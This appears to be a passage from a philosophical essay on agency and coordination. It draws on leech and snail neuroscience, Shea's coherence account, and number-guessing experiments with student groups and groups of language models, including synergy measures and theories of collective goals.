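Shared interests explain why coordination lasts and help predict where it will fail. A captive ant and its captors may work together smoothly today, but natural selection favours captives that escape. Selection doesn't favour a mouse's heart cells breaking away from its lungs, since neither can reproduce without the other. By this reasoning, coordination in a male with the t haplotype should fail in the testes but not in the control of body temperature.

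### How much conflict an agent can contain

Okasha says that small departures from unity are common in people, and that descriptions in terms of goals stop working when the departures are too many or too great, but he sets no limit. Queller and Strassmann's "very low" conflict is no more exact. A limit is hard to set partly because it is hard to decide what to measure. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, distinguishes potential conflict, in which interests differ, from actual conflict, in which the difference has physical effects such as fighting. Worker honeybees are all in potential conflict with each other over who produces males, but only a few lay eggs.

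The effects of conflict matter as well as its amount. Bourke reports the biologist Jacobus Boomsma's argument that conflict within an organism affects how it divides its resources, not how it obtains them, so the organism remains essentially intact. The t haplotype fits this well, since it mainly affects which sperm succeed. Bourke replies that conflict can still keep a group from becoming as unified as it otherwise could, which is why mechanisms such as policing matter.

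The amount of conflict can also change with circumstances. *Contextual organismality* argues against giving a group a fixed place on a scale of cooperation and conflict, and recommends studying the conditions that strengthen or dissolve its unity. Ratnieks and Visscher mention species in which workers produce sons only after the colony has lost its queen. Such a colony might pass Queller and Strassmann's test while it has a queen and fail it once she is gone.

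It seems better to ask how much conflict affects a particular activity than to look for one limit on conflict for the whole animal. A biologist can safely treat a carrier male as a single agent when explaining why he avoids cats, but the same assumption would be misleading when explaining why half of his sperm swim badly.

### A real pattern or a way of speaking

Okasha's own answer, which he offers as provisional, combines the two. The bee's wants are metaphorical, but the metaphor works because most of an organism's traits evolved to serve one overall result. He calls this "a real pattern in nature", which a list of separate functions would leave out.

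Okasha is more doubtful about the kind of goal-directedness that Nagel and Trestman tried to define. A tadpole's growth, a salmon's return to its home stream and a salamander's regrowth of a limb work in different ways. They may seem alike only because each reminds people of someone deliberately pursuing a goal. He thinks such processes form a real category only if they share something internal, most plausibly a state that represents the goal. His defence of unity of purpose therefore doesn't extend to every system that reaches the same result despite disturbances.

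A critic could accept this pattern but deny that it has much to do with agency. *Revising the Superorganism* attributes a honeybee colony's unity to the signals by which the colony regulates its members, and so to how the colony works now rather than to whose genes benefit. Recent accounts of agency also tend to start from present organization. A mouse with the t haplotype passes on its chromosomes unfairly, but by eating and keeping warm it still meets the basic goal described in *A Matter of Time* (2026), which is to preserve its own organization. Babcock and McShea (2024) treat agency as internal control, and on their account a gene that works against its neighbours still counts as internal.

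These accounts have more trouble with the infected ant, because the fluke is inside it too. The ant's nightly climb is under internal control if the fluke counts as part of the system, and under foreign control if it doesn't. Abel and colleagues raised this boundary problem in 2025, and evolutionary interests give a reason for choosing one boundary here. The fluke gains when a sheep eats the ant, so Queller and Strassmann would leave it out, while they would count the bacteria in an aphid's cells as part of the aphid.

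## A feeding leech: keeping several goals from undermining each other

An animal's goals can conflict even when each one benefits all its genes. A medicinal leech, a bloodsucking worm, has to eat and to escape whatever might hurt it. Both benefit all its genes, but it can't swim off while staying attached to its host. A leech usually swims or crawls away if someone touches its back end, but it largely ignores the touch while drinking blood.

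### How feeding weakens the sense of touch

*Decision Points* (Gaudry and Kristan, 2012) explains this by reviewing experiments the pair published in 2009. A leech's nerve cord has 21 nearly identical clusters of about 400 neurons each. Neurons called P cells respond to pressure on the skin and excite the neurons that make the leech bend, swim or pull back. Gaudry and Kristan opened the back half of a leech to put electrodes into single neurons, and left the front half free to feed on warm blood serum. They made a P cell fire and measured the response in the neurons it connects to. During feeding these responses shrank, some by more than half.

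Either the P cell was releasing less of its chemical transmitter, or the receiving neuron had become less sensitive to it. To find out which, the researchers made the P cell fire twice, half a second apart. The table uses invented numbers to show what each explanation predicts.

| Situation | First response | Second response | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not feeding | 4 mV | 2 mV | 0.5 |
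| Feeding, receiving neuron less sensitive | 2 mV | 1 mV | 0.5 |
| Feeding, P cell releases less | 2 mV | 1.6 mV | 0.8 |

If the receiving cell had become less sensitive, both responses would shrink in the same proportion. If the P cell released less transmitter the first time, it would have more left for the second, and the ratio of the second response to the first would rise. The ratio did rise, which suggests that the change is in the P cell. Adding serotonin, a chemical that changes how neurons respond, had the same two effects, and a drug that blocks serotonin reversed them, even in a feeding leech. The researchers don't know which neurons supply the serotonin, because stimulating the largest serotonin neurons did not reproduce the effect and they had not tested the others.

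The neurons that produce swimming still work during a meal. Cell 204, which can start swimming, lies two connections beyond the P cells. When the researchers injected current into it, the back half of the leech swam while the front half went on feeding. Gaudry and Kristan take this as evidence that drinking suppresses other behaviour only at the P cells. *A classic model animal in the 21st century*, a review of leech research, concludes only that any inhibition beyond the P cells is too weak to stop swimming from starting. That seems safer, because a strong injected current might overcome inhibition that would have stopped a natural signal.

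Weakening the P cells suppresses many responses at once, including some that seem harmless. A leech normally bends away from a touch on its side, but it does this much less while feeding, even though bending doesn't appear to interfere with drinking. Gaudry and Kristan suggest that the reduced bending may be a side effect, or that feeding may use some of the same neurons as bending.

A feeding leech still responds to the meal itself. It ignores quinine, a bitter chemical, on its lip but soon stops drinking if quinine reaches its gut. It also stops when its body is full, even if an experimenter has filled it with salt water. If the experimenter drains the blood as fast as the leech swallows it, the leech goes on drinking almost indefinitely. Fullness therefore seems to determine when it stops, rather than the number of swallows or the time spent drinking.

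### Cooperating or taking turns

The P cells could have stayed sensitive during a meal, as they seem to do in some other leeches. Gaudry and Kristan describe a comparison of six species that responded similarly to touch before feeding. During feeding, the three bloodsucking species responded far less, while the three flesh-eating species responded as before. So the touch response can vary separately from feeding, but in the bloodsuckers it depends on feeding.

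It is less certain that this dependence helps the leech get its meal. Swimming would normally interrupt feeding, but the dissected leech fed and swam at once, so that experiment can't show how much a swim would reduce the meal. A better test would be to block serotonin around the P cells of a whole leech, touch the leech while it feeds and measure how much blood it takes. The drug would have to act only around those cells, because leeches that lack serotonin lose interest in food.

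Even if the leech then took less blood, the P cells would contribute to an ordinary meal only by not interfering with it. A leech with no escape response would presumably feed at least as well as an ordinary one. During a meal, then, feeding and escape are more like two trains sharing a single track than two people carrying a sofa that neither could carry alone. A signal coordinates the trains by holding one while the other passes, but they have different destinations, and each would arrive sooner if the other didn't run.

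Over a year, however, the leech needs both food and safety, and neither can replace the other. Alternating between feeding and escaping can therefore help it survive, if the right activity takes priority. Suppose staying put after a touch carries a 5 per cent risk of death. A bloodsucker should stay if leaving its host carries a 30 per cent risk of starving before it finds another, while a flesh-eater should leave its worm if doing so carries only a 1 per cent risk of starving.

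Gaudry and Kristan explain the difference between the species in a similar way. A medicinal leech may wait a year or more between meals, and a single meal can increase its weight by more than 800 per cent. Bloodsucking probably evolved three times among the six species compared, and all three bloodsuckers give feeding priority. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that the order of priority suits the animal's way of life. This is evidence about why the priority evolved, and it doesn't show that an individual leech has survival as a goal.

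In a pond snail, the order is reversed, and touch interrupts feeding. In *Interneuronal Mechanism for Tinbergen's Hierarchical Model of Behavioral Choice*, Pirger, Crossley and colleagues (2014) gave sugar to 16 hungry snails and touched them as they fed. The snails pulled back and took about three fewer bites in the 20 seconds after the touch than in the 20 seconds before. The researchers traced both effects to a type of neuron called PeD12, which excites the neurons that withdraw the body and activates a second neuron that inhibits feeding. When they kept PeD12 from firing, a touch interrupted feeding much less.

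The snail therefore withdraws and stops biting largely because of a common cause inside its own nervous system. Pirger and colleagues describe this as competition between two otherwise independent networks. That description fits, because they found no sign that the feeding network helps the snail withdraw. Feeding stops during the withdrawal and resumes afterwards.

A leech's preference for warmth after a meal is a better candidate for cooperation. Gaudry and Kristan report a study of seven leeches kept at 21 °C. Before feeding, the leeches settled in water below 15 °C. A day after a meal, they chose water as warm as 24 °C, and they still preferred warmer water for up to ten days. Biologists think the warmth helps digestion. If so, seeking warmth adds to what the leech gets from its meal, whereas ignoring a touch only keeps the meal from being interrupted. An experimenter could test this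 by comparing how quickly fed leeches digest blood in cool and warm water.

### Shea's two dimensions of agency

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that agency has at least two dimensions. One is how sophisticated a system's mechanisms are for representing goals and working out how to achieve them. The other is how sophisticated its mechanisms are for keeping its goals and actions coherent. He uses "coherence" loosely to mean that an agent shouldn't act in ways that undermine its own aims. This is a weaker requirement than Trestman's coherence, if Trestman's is read as requiring behaviours to make one another's results more robust.

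Shea's argument starts from a disagreement about what it is to represent a goal. Some philosophers, often inspired by Daniel Dennett, attribute goals to a system because doing so makes sense of a pattern in its behaviour. This already requires some coherence. If a woman walked toward a door and away from it all day, an observer would have little reason to say she wanted to leave. Other philosophers treat goals as real states inside the system, which an investigator could identify one at a time. On their view, a system could contain any number of conflicting goals, so Shea thinks they need to add coherence as a separate requirement.

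His own example, from *Representation and Agency* (a summary he published in April 2026), is a guest at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also wants his friends' respect, which he would lose by gorging himself. The guest has to weigh the two aims fairly consistently. If he sacrifices respect for food at one moment and food for respect the next, he may end up with little of either, however good he is at working out how to get each.

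Shea thinks the danger of incoherence grows as the control of behaviour becomes more complex. One reason may be that the number of possible conflicts rises quickly, from one pair with two goals to 45 pairs with ten. Another is that complex control allows longer projects, which give a system more opportunities to change course. Suppose a hungry, thirsty dog stands midway between a bowl of food and a bowl of water 10 metres apart, and walks in steps of 1 metre. If it sticks with one bowl, it arrives in 5 steps. If it chooses again at random before every step, it needs 25 on average to reach either bowl. With the bowls 100 metres apart, the figures are 50 steps and 2,500. The delay comes from switching between goals, since every step takes the dog directly toward the bowl it has just chosen.

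Shea calls a mechanism a coherence mechanism if it makes a system trade off its goals against one another in a relatively stable way. The leech's weakened P cells come close to being a very simple mechanism of this kind. They keep escape from interrupting a meal, but they don't weigh escape against feeding. Leeches keep feeding even while researchers dissect them, whereas a more sophisticated mechanism would let a serious enough injury interrupt the meal. The comparison is also loose because Shea is discussing systems that represent their goals, and the experiments don't show that leeches do.

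He applies the argument to artificial intelligence, where researchers often equate agency with the capacity to pursue and achieve goals. He says engineers who want to build AI agents will need to design or train them to have capacities for consistency and unity of purpose. Accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, for example, Dung rates systems on goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. The list doesn't include coherence, although good long-term planning would probably require some.

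### Goals as means to other goals

In Shea's example, the buffet guest has two goals whose only connection is that they can conflict. Barandiaran and Rama propose a network of means and ends in which single coordinated movements are at the bottom and all of an animal's goals lead up to its self-maintenance at the top.

Barandiaran and Rama illustrate the network with a person at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. They call the drink and the glass a conjunctional branch because both are necessary. The ways of getting the drink form a disjunctional branch because any one of them will do. The guest finds none in the refrigerator or the pantry, tries a shop and finally gets some at a café. If the café had none, the guest could have iced tea instead, which might serve the same higher goal of feeling at ease among friends.

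This structure helps to separate two kinds of error that Barandiaran and Rama describe, a lack of coordination within a branch and a lack of coordination across branches. Their main example is a mistake that babies make at 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds' delay, the baby reaches for A again. In versions that require only looking, babies don't reliably make this mistake. The baby seems to have one goal, finding the toy, and the practised reach no longer serves it.

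The greedy guest at Shea's buffet may coordinate his eyes, hands and mouth perfectly to get food and still lose his friends' respect. Unlike the baby, who needs to coordinate its movements better for one goal, he has to reconcile two goals. An observer can judge the baby's reach by whether it finds the toy, but no single result shows how much respect the guest should give up for a second plate of food.

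The top of Barandiaran and Rama's network might provide a common standard. If eating and friendship both help to maintain the guest's way of life, he could compare what each contributes. But the network shows only which goals support which others, not how much of one to give up for another. Barandiaran and Rama recognize that people make such trade-offs (their drinker wants ginger ale cold but not too cold, and soon, but not at any cost), but they don't offer a rule for making them.

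Someone who always puts parties before sleep trades the two off in a stable way, so she could satisfy Shea's requirement while ruining her health. Barandiaran and Rama could still call this an error if it endangered the rest of her activities. They compare a habit to a river that deepens its own bed, since each repetition makes the next more likely. A single habit, they say, is more like a parasite than a subject, and only a web of habits that depend on one another gives an animal an identity of its own. The drawback is that an observer must know a lot about how a person's activities support each other before calling any of them a mistake.

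### Threshold or matter of degree

In his title, Shea says that agency should require "some" unity of purpose, which suggests a minimum, but he also describes coherence mechanisms as a dimension along which systems can be more or less agentive. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon summarize his view more strictly, saying that an agent needs representations that are in some sense coherent and a mechanism for keeping them so.

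A high threshold for coherence would exclude many people. Suppose that every evening for a month, a man sets his alarm for six so that he can go running, and every morning he switches it off and goes back to sleep. He keeps defeating his own plan, but he is still plainly an agent. Shea grants that substantial incoherence is normal in human action, so any minimum must be low enough to allow for it.

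Some minimum is still plausible. If the dog's bowls were a kilometre apart and it chose between them again at every step, it would need about 250,000 steps on average to reach one, and it would probably collapse first. Its brain might represent both bowls, but the dog would be almost unable to act on either representation. The minimum may therefore come from goal-directedness itself, since a system that changes course this often no longer tends to reach any of its goals.

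Above that minimum, the amount of coherence is a poor measure of agency. A thermostat with one target never undermines itself, and a feeding leech is more single-minded than most people are when they eat. Shea avoids ranking them above people because his dimension concerns how sophisticated the mechanisms are, and people have many more goals to reconcile.

Sophistication is harder to measure than coherence, and an elaborate mechanism may not work. The man with the alarm might reflect on his priorities every evening and still not run. Comparing what a system does with and without the mechanism partly solves this problem. If he runs on 3 mornings out of 30 with the alarm beside his bed, and on 20 out of 30 after he moves it across the room, the new arrangement has made him more coherent. He still breaks his plan on a third of mornings. The thermostat never departs from its target, but it has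 no second goal to reconcile with it.

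## Groups that must reach a number together: complementary contributions

A group with a shared goal can also fail if every member corrects the same mistake at once. Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, studied this problem with a game they called Group Binary Search. A computer picks a target between 51 and 100, and each player enters a number from 0 to 50, so no player can reach the target alone. The computer adds up the numbers and sends every player the same message. In some games the message gives only the direction of the error ("too high"), and in others it also gives the size ("too high by 17"). The players can't talk and never learn one another's numbers. They keep trying until the sum equals the target or 15 rounds have passed.

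### When everyone corrects the error

Suppose Ines, Jack and Mei each enter 20 when the target is 70. The computer tells them they are too low by 10.

| | Ines | Jack | Mei | Sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | −10 |
| Second round, if all three correct fully | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | +20 |
| Third round, if they do so again | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | −40 |
| Second round, if only Ines corrects | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 0 |

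Adding 10 would be the right move for any one of them if the other two stayed where they were. When all three do it, the error doubles every round. More generally, if the error is e and each player i removes a share aᵢ of it, the next error is

(1 − Σaᵢ)e.

The group hits the target when the shares add up to 1. Three full corrections add up to 3, which turns an error of e into −2e. Seventeen full corrections would turn it into −16e, if the limits of 0 and 50 didn't stop the players first.

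Equal shares of a third would also add up to 1, but players can enter only whole numbers. They could remove an error of 9 by moving 3 each. To remove an error of 10, at least one player has to move by a different amount from the others, and they cannot discuss who it will be.

Players who know only the direction of the error have the same difficulty. Suppose all three use binary search, always guessing the middle of the range that remains. They each enter 25, then 12, 18, 21 and 23. Three entries of 23 sum to 69, which is too low, so they all enter 24, and the sum is 72. No whole number lies between 23 and 24, so they can't reach 70 until one of them enters a different number from the other two.

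### What the students did

Roberts and Goldstone tested 106 students in 18 groups of 2 to 17. Each group played ten games, alternating between the two kinds of message. The table shows the average number of rounds the groups needed.

| Group size | Direction and size of error | Direction only |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 players | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 4–7 players | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| 10–17 players | 11.1 | 12.0 |

One person searching for the target alone, told only the direction of the error, would need about 4.6 rounds on average. The extra rounds that groups need give some idea of how much coordination slows them down. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses the same human data and ranks the group sizes in the same order, but gives higher averages for the direction-only games, such as 9.3 rounds for the smallest groups.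 It also reports that the largest groups solved only half of the games with full feedback and 35 per cent of the others.

Groups of all sizes improved with practice, but rarely by splitting the error equally. When the error divided evenly among the players, about 15 per cent of players in small groups moved by an equal share, and nobody in the large groups did. Instead, players made smaller adjustments after the message changed from "too high" to "too low" or the reverse. In simulations of the direction-only games, simulated players who followed this rule needed 10.3 rounds on average, close to the students' 10.5. Those whose adjustments shrank at random times needed 12.

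The simulated players respond only to the message and have no expectations about one another. Their success suggests that groups can reach the target as fast as human groups do without anyone predicting what the others will do. The players still compensate through a shared variable, as the skin vessels and sweat glands do.

### Members who hold still

In the large groups, each member's adjustments became more consistent as a game went on. Over successive games, the members also tended to become more different from one another, with some adjusting a lot and others little or not at all, although this trend was clear only when they knew the size of the error. Large groups whose members differed more found the target sooner. In small groups, the members grew more alike, and their differences didn't predict how quickly a group found the target.

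It helps if some players leave their numbers unchanged, especially near the target, and it helps more if the group has settled who will adjust. Suppose ten players' total is 1 below the target. If they all add 1, the total will be 9 too high. If each independently adds 1 with a probability of one in ten, the chance that exactly one does so is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. If the same player always makes the adjustment while the other nine leave their numbers unchanged, they are certain to succeed.

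Maini and colleagues found that the share of students who kept the same number throughout a game with full feedback rose from 4 per cent in the smallest groups to 12 per cent in the medium ones and 19 per cent in the largest. When Roberts and Goldstone interviewed the players afterwards, many in the large groups said they had stopped adjusting near the target because they assumed someone else would do it. At least one person in every large group had deliberately moved in the wrong direction to cancel the others' expected overreaction, which slowed the groups down.

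The evidence for roles comes from only four large groups, and some students may simply have been cautious or bored, although they had a reason to try because they could leave earlier if their group did well. A better test would be to move people between groups, which Roberts and Goldstone suggest for studying the influence of a group's history. If a student who held still among 17 players adjusted normally in a pair, caution or boredom would be a poor explanation. The theory in *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups* (Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues, 2023) predicts such a change, because under it roles emerge when each member tries to complement what they expect the others to do.

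### Synergy and redundancy

Researchers have also looked for complementary contributions with information theory, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of sending a message in two letters. If both letters contain the whole message, they are redundant. If one is in code and the other explains how to decode it, the message can be read only with both letters. This second kind of information is called informational synergy.

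The standard mathematical example is the exclusive-or, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A two-player version of the number game follows this rule if the target is 70 and each player tosses a coin to decide between 30 and 40.

| First player | Second player | Sum | Hit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 60 | No |
| 30 | 40 | 70 | Yes |
| 40 | 30 | 70 | Yes |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | No |

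Someone who knows only one player's number, such as that the first player entered 30, has an even chance of guessing whether the players hit the target. Someone who knows both numbers can be certain. Each number alone carries 0 bits of information about the result, and the two together carry 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

Most cases are mixtures. Partial information decomposition, a method that Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ carry about a target Y into four parts:

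I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy.

The information that the first source alone provides about Y, I(X₁; Y), is the redundancy plus the information unique to X₁, and the same holds for the second source. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that this gives three equations for four unknowns. An investigator has to define one of the four before calculating the others.

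Synergy about the result is not the same as coordination. The two players above are tossing coins, and neither responds to the other. If they learned to coordinate, so that the first always entered 30 and the second always entered 40, they would hit 70 every time. Their numbers would then carry no information about whether they had succeeded, because there would be nothing left to find out. In this game, synergy about success is at its highest when the players ignore each other and disappears when they coordinate perfectly. (Motor synergy is almost the reverse, since its clearest cases are those in which the result never varies.)

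### Language models in the same game

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a version of the game to test whether a group of language models is more than a collection of individuals. Each group had ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The copies weren't told how many others were playing, and their only feedback was whether the sum was too high or too low. Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended binary search. The persona prompt also gave each copy an invented character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Riedl calls it the theory-of-mind prompt, after the ability to reason about what others think.

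Riedl avoided the problem with the two coin-tossers by measuring how well the agents' guesses predicted what would happen next, rather than whether the group had succeeded. One measure took two agents at a time and calculated the synergy in their current guesses about their next pair of guesses. Another used the group's error V and the individual guesses X₁ to X₁₀:

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

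One measure is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the sum of what each agent's guess predicts separately. Another measure compared how well three agents' guesses jointly predicted the next error with how well the best pair among them did. Riedl also tested whether individual agents consistently guessed higher or lower than an equal share of the target.

For comparison, Riedl shuffled the records in two main ways, much as in the shuffle test for the two fingers. Swapping guesses among agents within a round destroys any stable roles. Rearranging short blocks of rounds disrupts how the agents' behaviour develops over time. Riedl also simulated agents that followed strict binary search, which generally failed unless the target was a multiple of the group size, as Ines, Jack and Mei would.

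| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predict the next error | No | No | Yes |
| Stable differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

Agents prompted to complement one another showed the most stable differences, and theirs were the only guesses that jointly predicted the group's next error. Riedl concludes that these groups developed complementary roles directed at the goal. But they were the least likely to show pairwise synergy. The guesses of three agents predicted the next error no better than those of the best pair among them, so Riedl describes their behaviour as robust but redundant.

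The stable differences are weaker evidence of complementary roles than they may seem. When a group is close to its target, any agents above an equal share must be balanced by others below it, whether or not they have adjusted to each other. The prompt is also a common cause, since it instructed every agent to look for a complementary role, though it didn't specify which agents should guess high and which low. Some agents did take the others into account in their written reasoning, including one that chose 8 to cover the lower numbers in case others picked 9 or 10.

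Predictability is also a doubtful sign of coordination, because a group that swung regularly between too high and too low would be easy to predict but would never reach the target. With GPT-4.1, the groups' success rate didn't differ significantly between the three prompts.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. In three of them, groups succeeded more often with the theory-of-mind prompt than with the plain prompt, but in two of those three the persona prompt worked better still. With Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, 51 per cent of groups succeeded with the plain prompt, 71 per cent with personas and 58 per cent when the agents also had to think about the others. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck in long chains of reasoning about what the other players might be doing, so Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

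### Overreaction and constant switching

Maini and colleagues compared groups of language models with the students. When players were told the size of the error, the students together removed about 77 per cent of it in the next round, while the models on average moved 139 per cent of the way to the target. Overshooting by this much can't be the whole problem, because the error would still shrink from 20 to −8, then 3, then −1. But the models also kept changing their guesses near the target. If the total of ten players' guesses is too low by 1 and each player raises their guess by just 1, the new total is too high by 9. Some students kept the same number for a whole game, but no model did.

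Asking the models to take different roles didn't reliably help. In small groups, Maini and colleagues told the models to develop a consistent and distinctive way of reacting, and also gave them the sum itself. These groups needed more rounds in five of the six combinations of model and feedback. Groups that mixed different models behaved more diversely but performed no better. Differences between members help only if they are the right kind, since a group still overreacts when every member overreacts in its own way.

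Training had a clearer effect. The researchers rewarded a smaller model for keeping its previous guess when it gave a sensible reason, and tested it at several stages of training. At first it almost never kept a guess, and by the end it almost always did. Groups of models from the intermediate stages tended to solve the most games. This supports the ten-player calculation, in which groups do best when some players adjust and others don't. It doesn't show that the trained models had roles, since the result would be similar if each model independently kept its guess some of the time.

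All these experiments used models that are now old. The models' failures show which problems a group has to overcome in this game, but newer models may well have overcome them.

### How far to trust the synergy figures

Researchers don't agree on how to measure informational synergy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, and some of the properties researchers want from a measure contradict one another. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, a 2025 paper, proves that three requirements can't all hold, even though each extends a basic feature of ordinary information theory.

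Whether there is any synergy can depend on the choice of redundancy measure. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and Y is the pair of results. Together the coins carry 2 bits about Y, and each carries 1. Intuitively, each coin supplies its own bit, so there is no redundancy and no synergy. But Williams and Beer's original measure counts 1 bit of redundancy, because each coin provides the same amount of information about Y, even though the information is about different parts of Y. This leaves no information unique to either coin and 1 bit of synergy.

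This matters for the pairwise results because Riedl used Williams and Beer's measure, with two agents' guesses as the predictors and a target that was also a pair. The measure could still show synergy between the agents if each agent's next guess depended only on its own last guess. The alternative measure that Riedl used as a check has the same fault. The shuffled records protect against it only partly, since rearranging blocks of rounds breaks up each agent's own habits as well as any links between agents.

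Stricter checks gave conflicting results. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and removed each agent's steady drift, the plain and persona groups showed significant pairwise synergy and the theory-of-mind groups didn't. When Riedl instead removed what the simulated binary searchers would have done, only the theory-of-mind groups showed it. Riedl considers the second check better because it removes the effect of simply following the feedback. That argument is reasonable, but the finding needs an independent test because it reverses with the method of analysis.

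The games are also short. Two agents whose guesses are each either high or low have four possible states per round, so there are 16 possible combinations across two consecutive rounds. A game of 15 rounds has only 14 such transitions, too few for every combination to occur. With so little data, chance patterns look like information. Riedl corrected for this and kept the calculations small by looking mainly at pairs, so synergy among larger sets of agents could have gone unnoticed. On the measure based on the group's error, only about 3.5 per cent of groups were individually significant, fewer than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. The combined result was still highly significant, which can happen if many groups fall just short of the threshold.

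Synergy alone may not help a group succeed. In Riedl's analysis of the first ten rounds, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl suggests that redundancy keeps the agents aligned on the goal, while synergy reflects their different contributions. The theory-of-mind prompt may have helped groups indirectly by increasing synergy, but this effect fell just short of statistical significance.

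Some researchers use "synergy" to describe performance instead. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) defines strong synergy as a team outperforming its best member. On machine-learning tests, teams of language models fell short of their best member's performance by 6 to 41 per cent. The number game can't show synergy in this sense, because no member could play it alone. The two coin-tossers have the maximum informational synergy but hit their target only half the time.

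### Collective goals

Each student wanted the sum to equal the target, but that doesn't settle whether their actions together had that goal. Philosophers usually look to people's minds to distinguish acting jointly from acting side by side. Many say that people who act jointly have a shared intention, though they disagree about what that is. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, try to draw the distinction without mentioning intentions or any other states of the people involved.

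Butterfill and Sinigaglia distinguish distributive statements from collective ones. "Tiny leaves fell from a tree" is distributive because it means that each leaf fell, while "tiny leaves blocked a drain" is collective because no single leaf blocked it. They argue that statements about goals can also be either. Suppose two hunters who know nothing of each other shoot the same bear at the same moment, and the two shots together kill it, though neither would have done so alone. Each hunter's action had the goal of killing the bear, so the goal is distributive. If two friends plan the hunt and fire together, killing the bear is also a collective goal of their actions, because the actions are coordinated in a way that would normally help to achieve it.

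A shared intention may coordinate a group's actions, but so may a scent trail, as in ants that farm fungus. According to Butterfill (2025), in *Lecture 09*, a result is a collective goal of a group's actions if the actions are coordinated and coordination of that type normally makes the result more likely. A group of language models could therefore have a collective goal even if nobody knows whether a language model has intentions.

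The students in the large groups plausibly meet both conditions. Their adjustments depended on one another through the shared message, and a group normally gets closer to the target when its members make smaller adjustments or keep their numbers unchanged near it. Ines, Jack and Mei meet only the first condition. Each of them corrects the whole error, so their dependence on one another drives the sum away from 70. In choosing numbers, they are like the village hunters, who share an aim but have no coordination that serves it.

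This verdict may seem harsh, because if the three were friends who had sat down to play together, most people would say they were acting jointly, only badly. Butterfill and Sinigaglia could reply that other parts of the friends' activity are helpfully coordinated, since the friends play at the same time, pursue the same target and stop when they reach it. The account would then apply separately to different aspects of one activity, so the friends would be playing the game jointly without choosing their numbers jointly.

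Butterfill and Sinigaglia don't fully endorse the account. They report that audiences disagree about almost every example, including the hunters, and that some critics think joint action also needs cooperation or commitment. They propose to settle these disagreements by finding out which mechanisms produce collective goals, and whether the same mechanisms produce cooperation and commitment. The account also assumes that the players' actions are coordinated, so an investigator still has to find out whether they are.

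### Whether a coordinated group is an agent

A collective goal belongs to actions. Butterfill and Sinigaglia avoid saying that it also belongs to an agent, since someone might accept that an ant's action has the goal of feeding a fungus and still deny that the ant has goals. The same caution applies to groups. When two people carry a sofa downstairs, their actions have a collective goal, but few would say that the pair becomes a third agent while carrying it.

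Riedl goes further for the groups given the theory-of-mind prompt, writing that they operate as a "dynamically stable, integrated, goal-directed unit". Riedl adds that synergy is a structural property, from which no one should infer sophisticated thought or consciousness. Riedl and Rosas say that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. Even if this condition were also sufficient for emergence, it wouldn't be sufficient for agency, because two people tossing coins would meet it.

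Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition of agency gives a more detailed answer. It requires a boundary, a source of action, norms, and the regulation of what happens according to those norms. The student groups do regulate the sum, but the experimenter decided who was in each group and the computer set the target. A group's only action as a whole is to produce a sum, and the computer does the adding. Nothing in the experiment suggests that if a student had walked out, the others would have looked for a replacement to keep the group in existence. A student group meets the regulation requirement fairly well and the other three poorly, however well its members coordinate.

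A group of 17 students might still count as an agent for an hour under Ball's looser description, which requires only goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment. The group brings the sum closer to the target, and over ten games its members also change how they react. But if this is enough, calling the group an agent adds little to saying that it is goal-directed.

Evidence beyond how well the members work together would strengthen the case that a group is an agent. Four musicians hired for one evening may play in time as precisely as a string quartet that has existed for thirty years. But the quartet has replaced players who left, turned down concerts that didn't suit it and changed the kind of music it plays. It has a much better claim to be an agent, even though a listener might not be able to tell the two groups' recordings apart.
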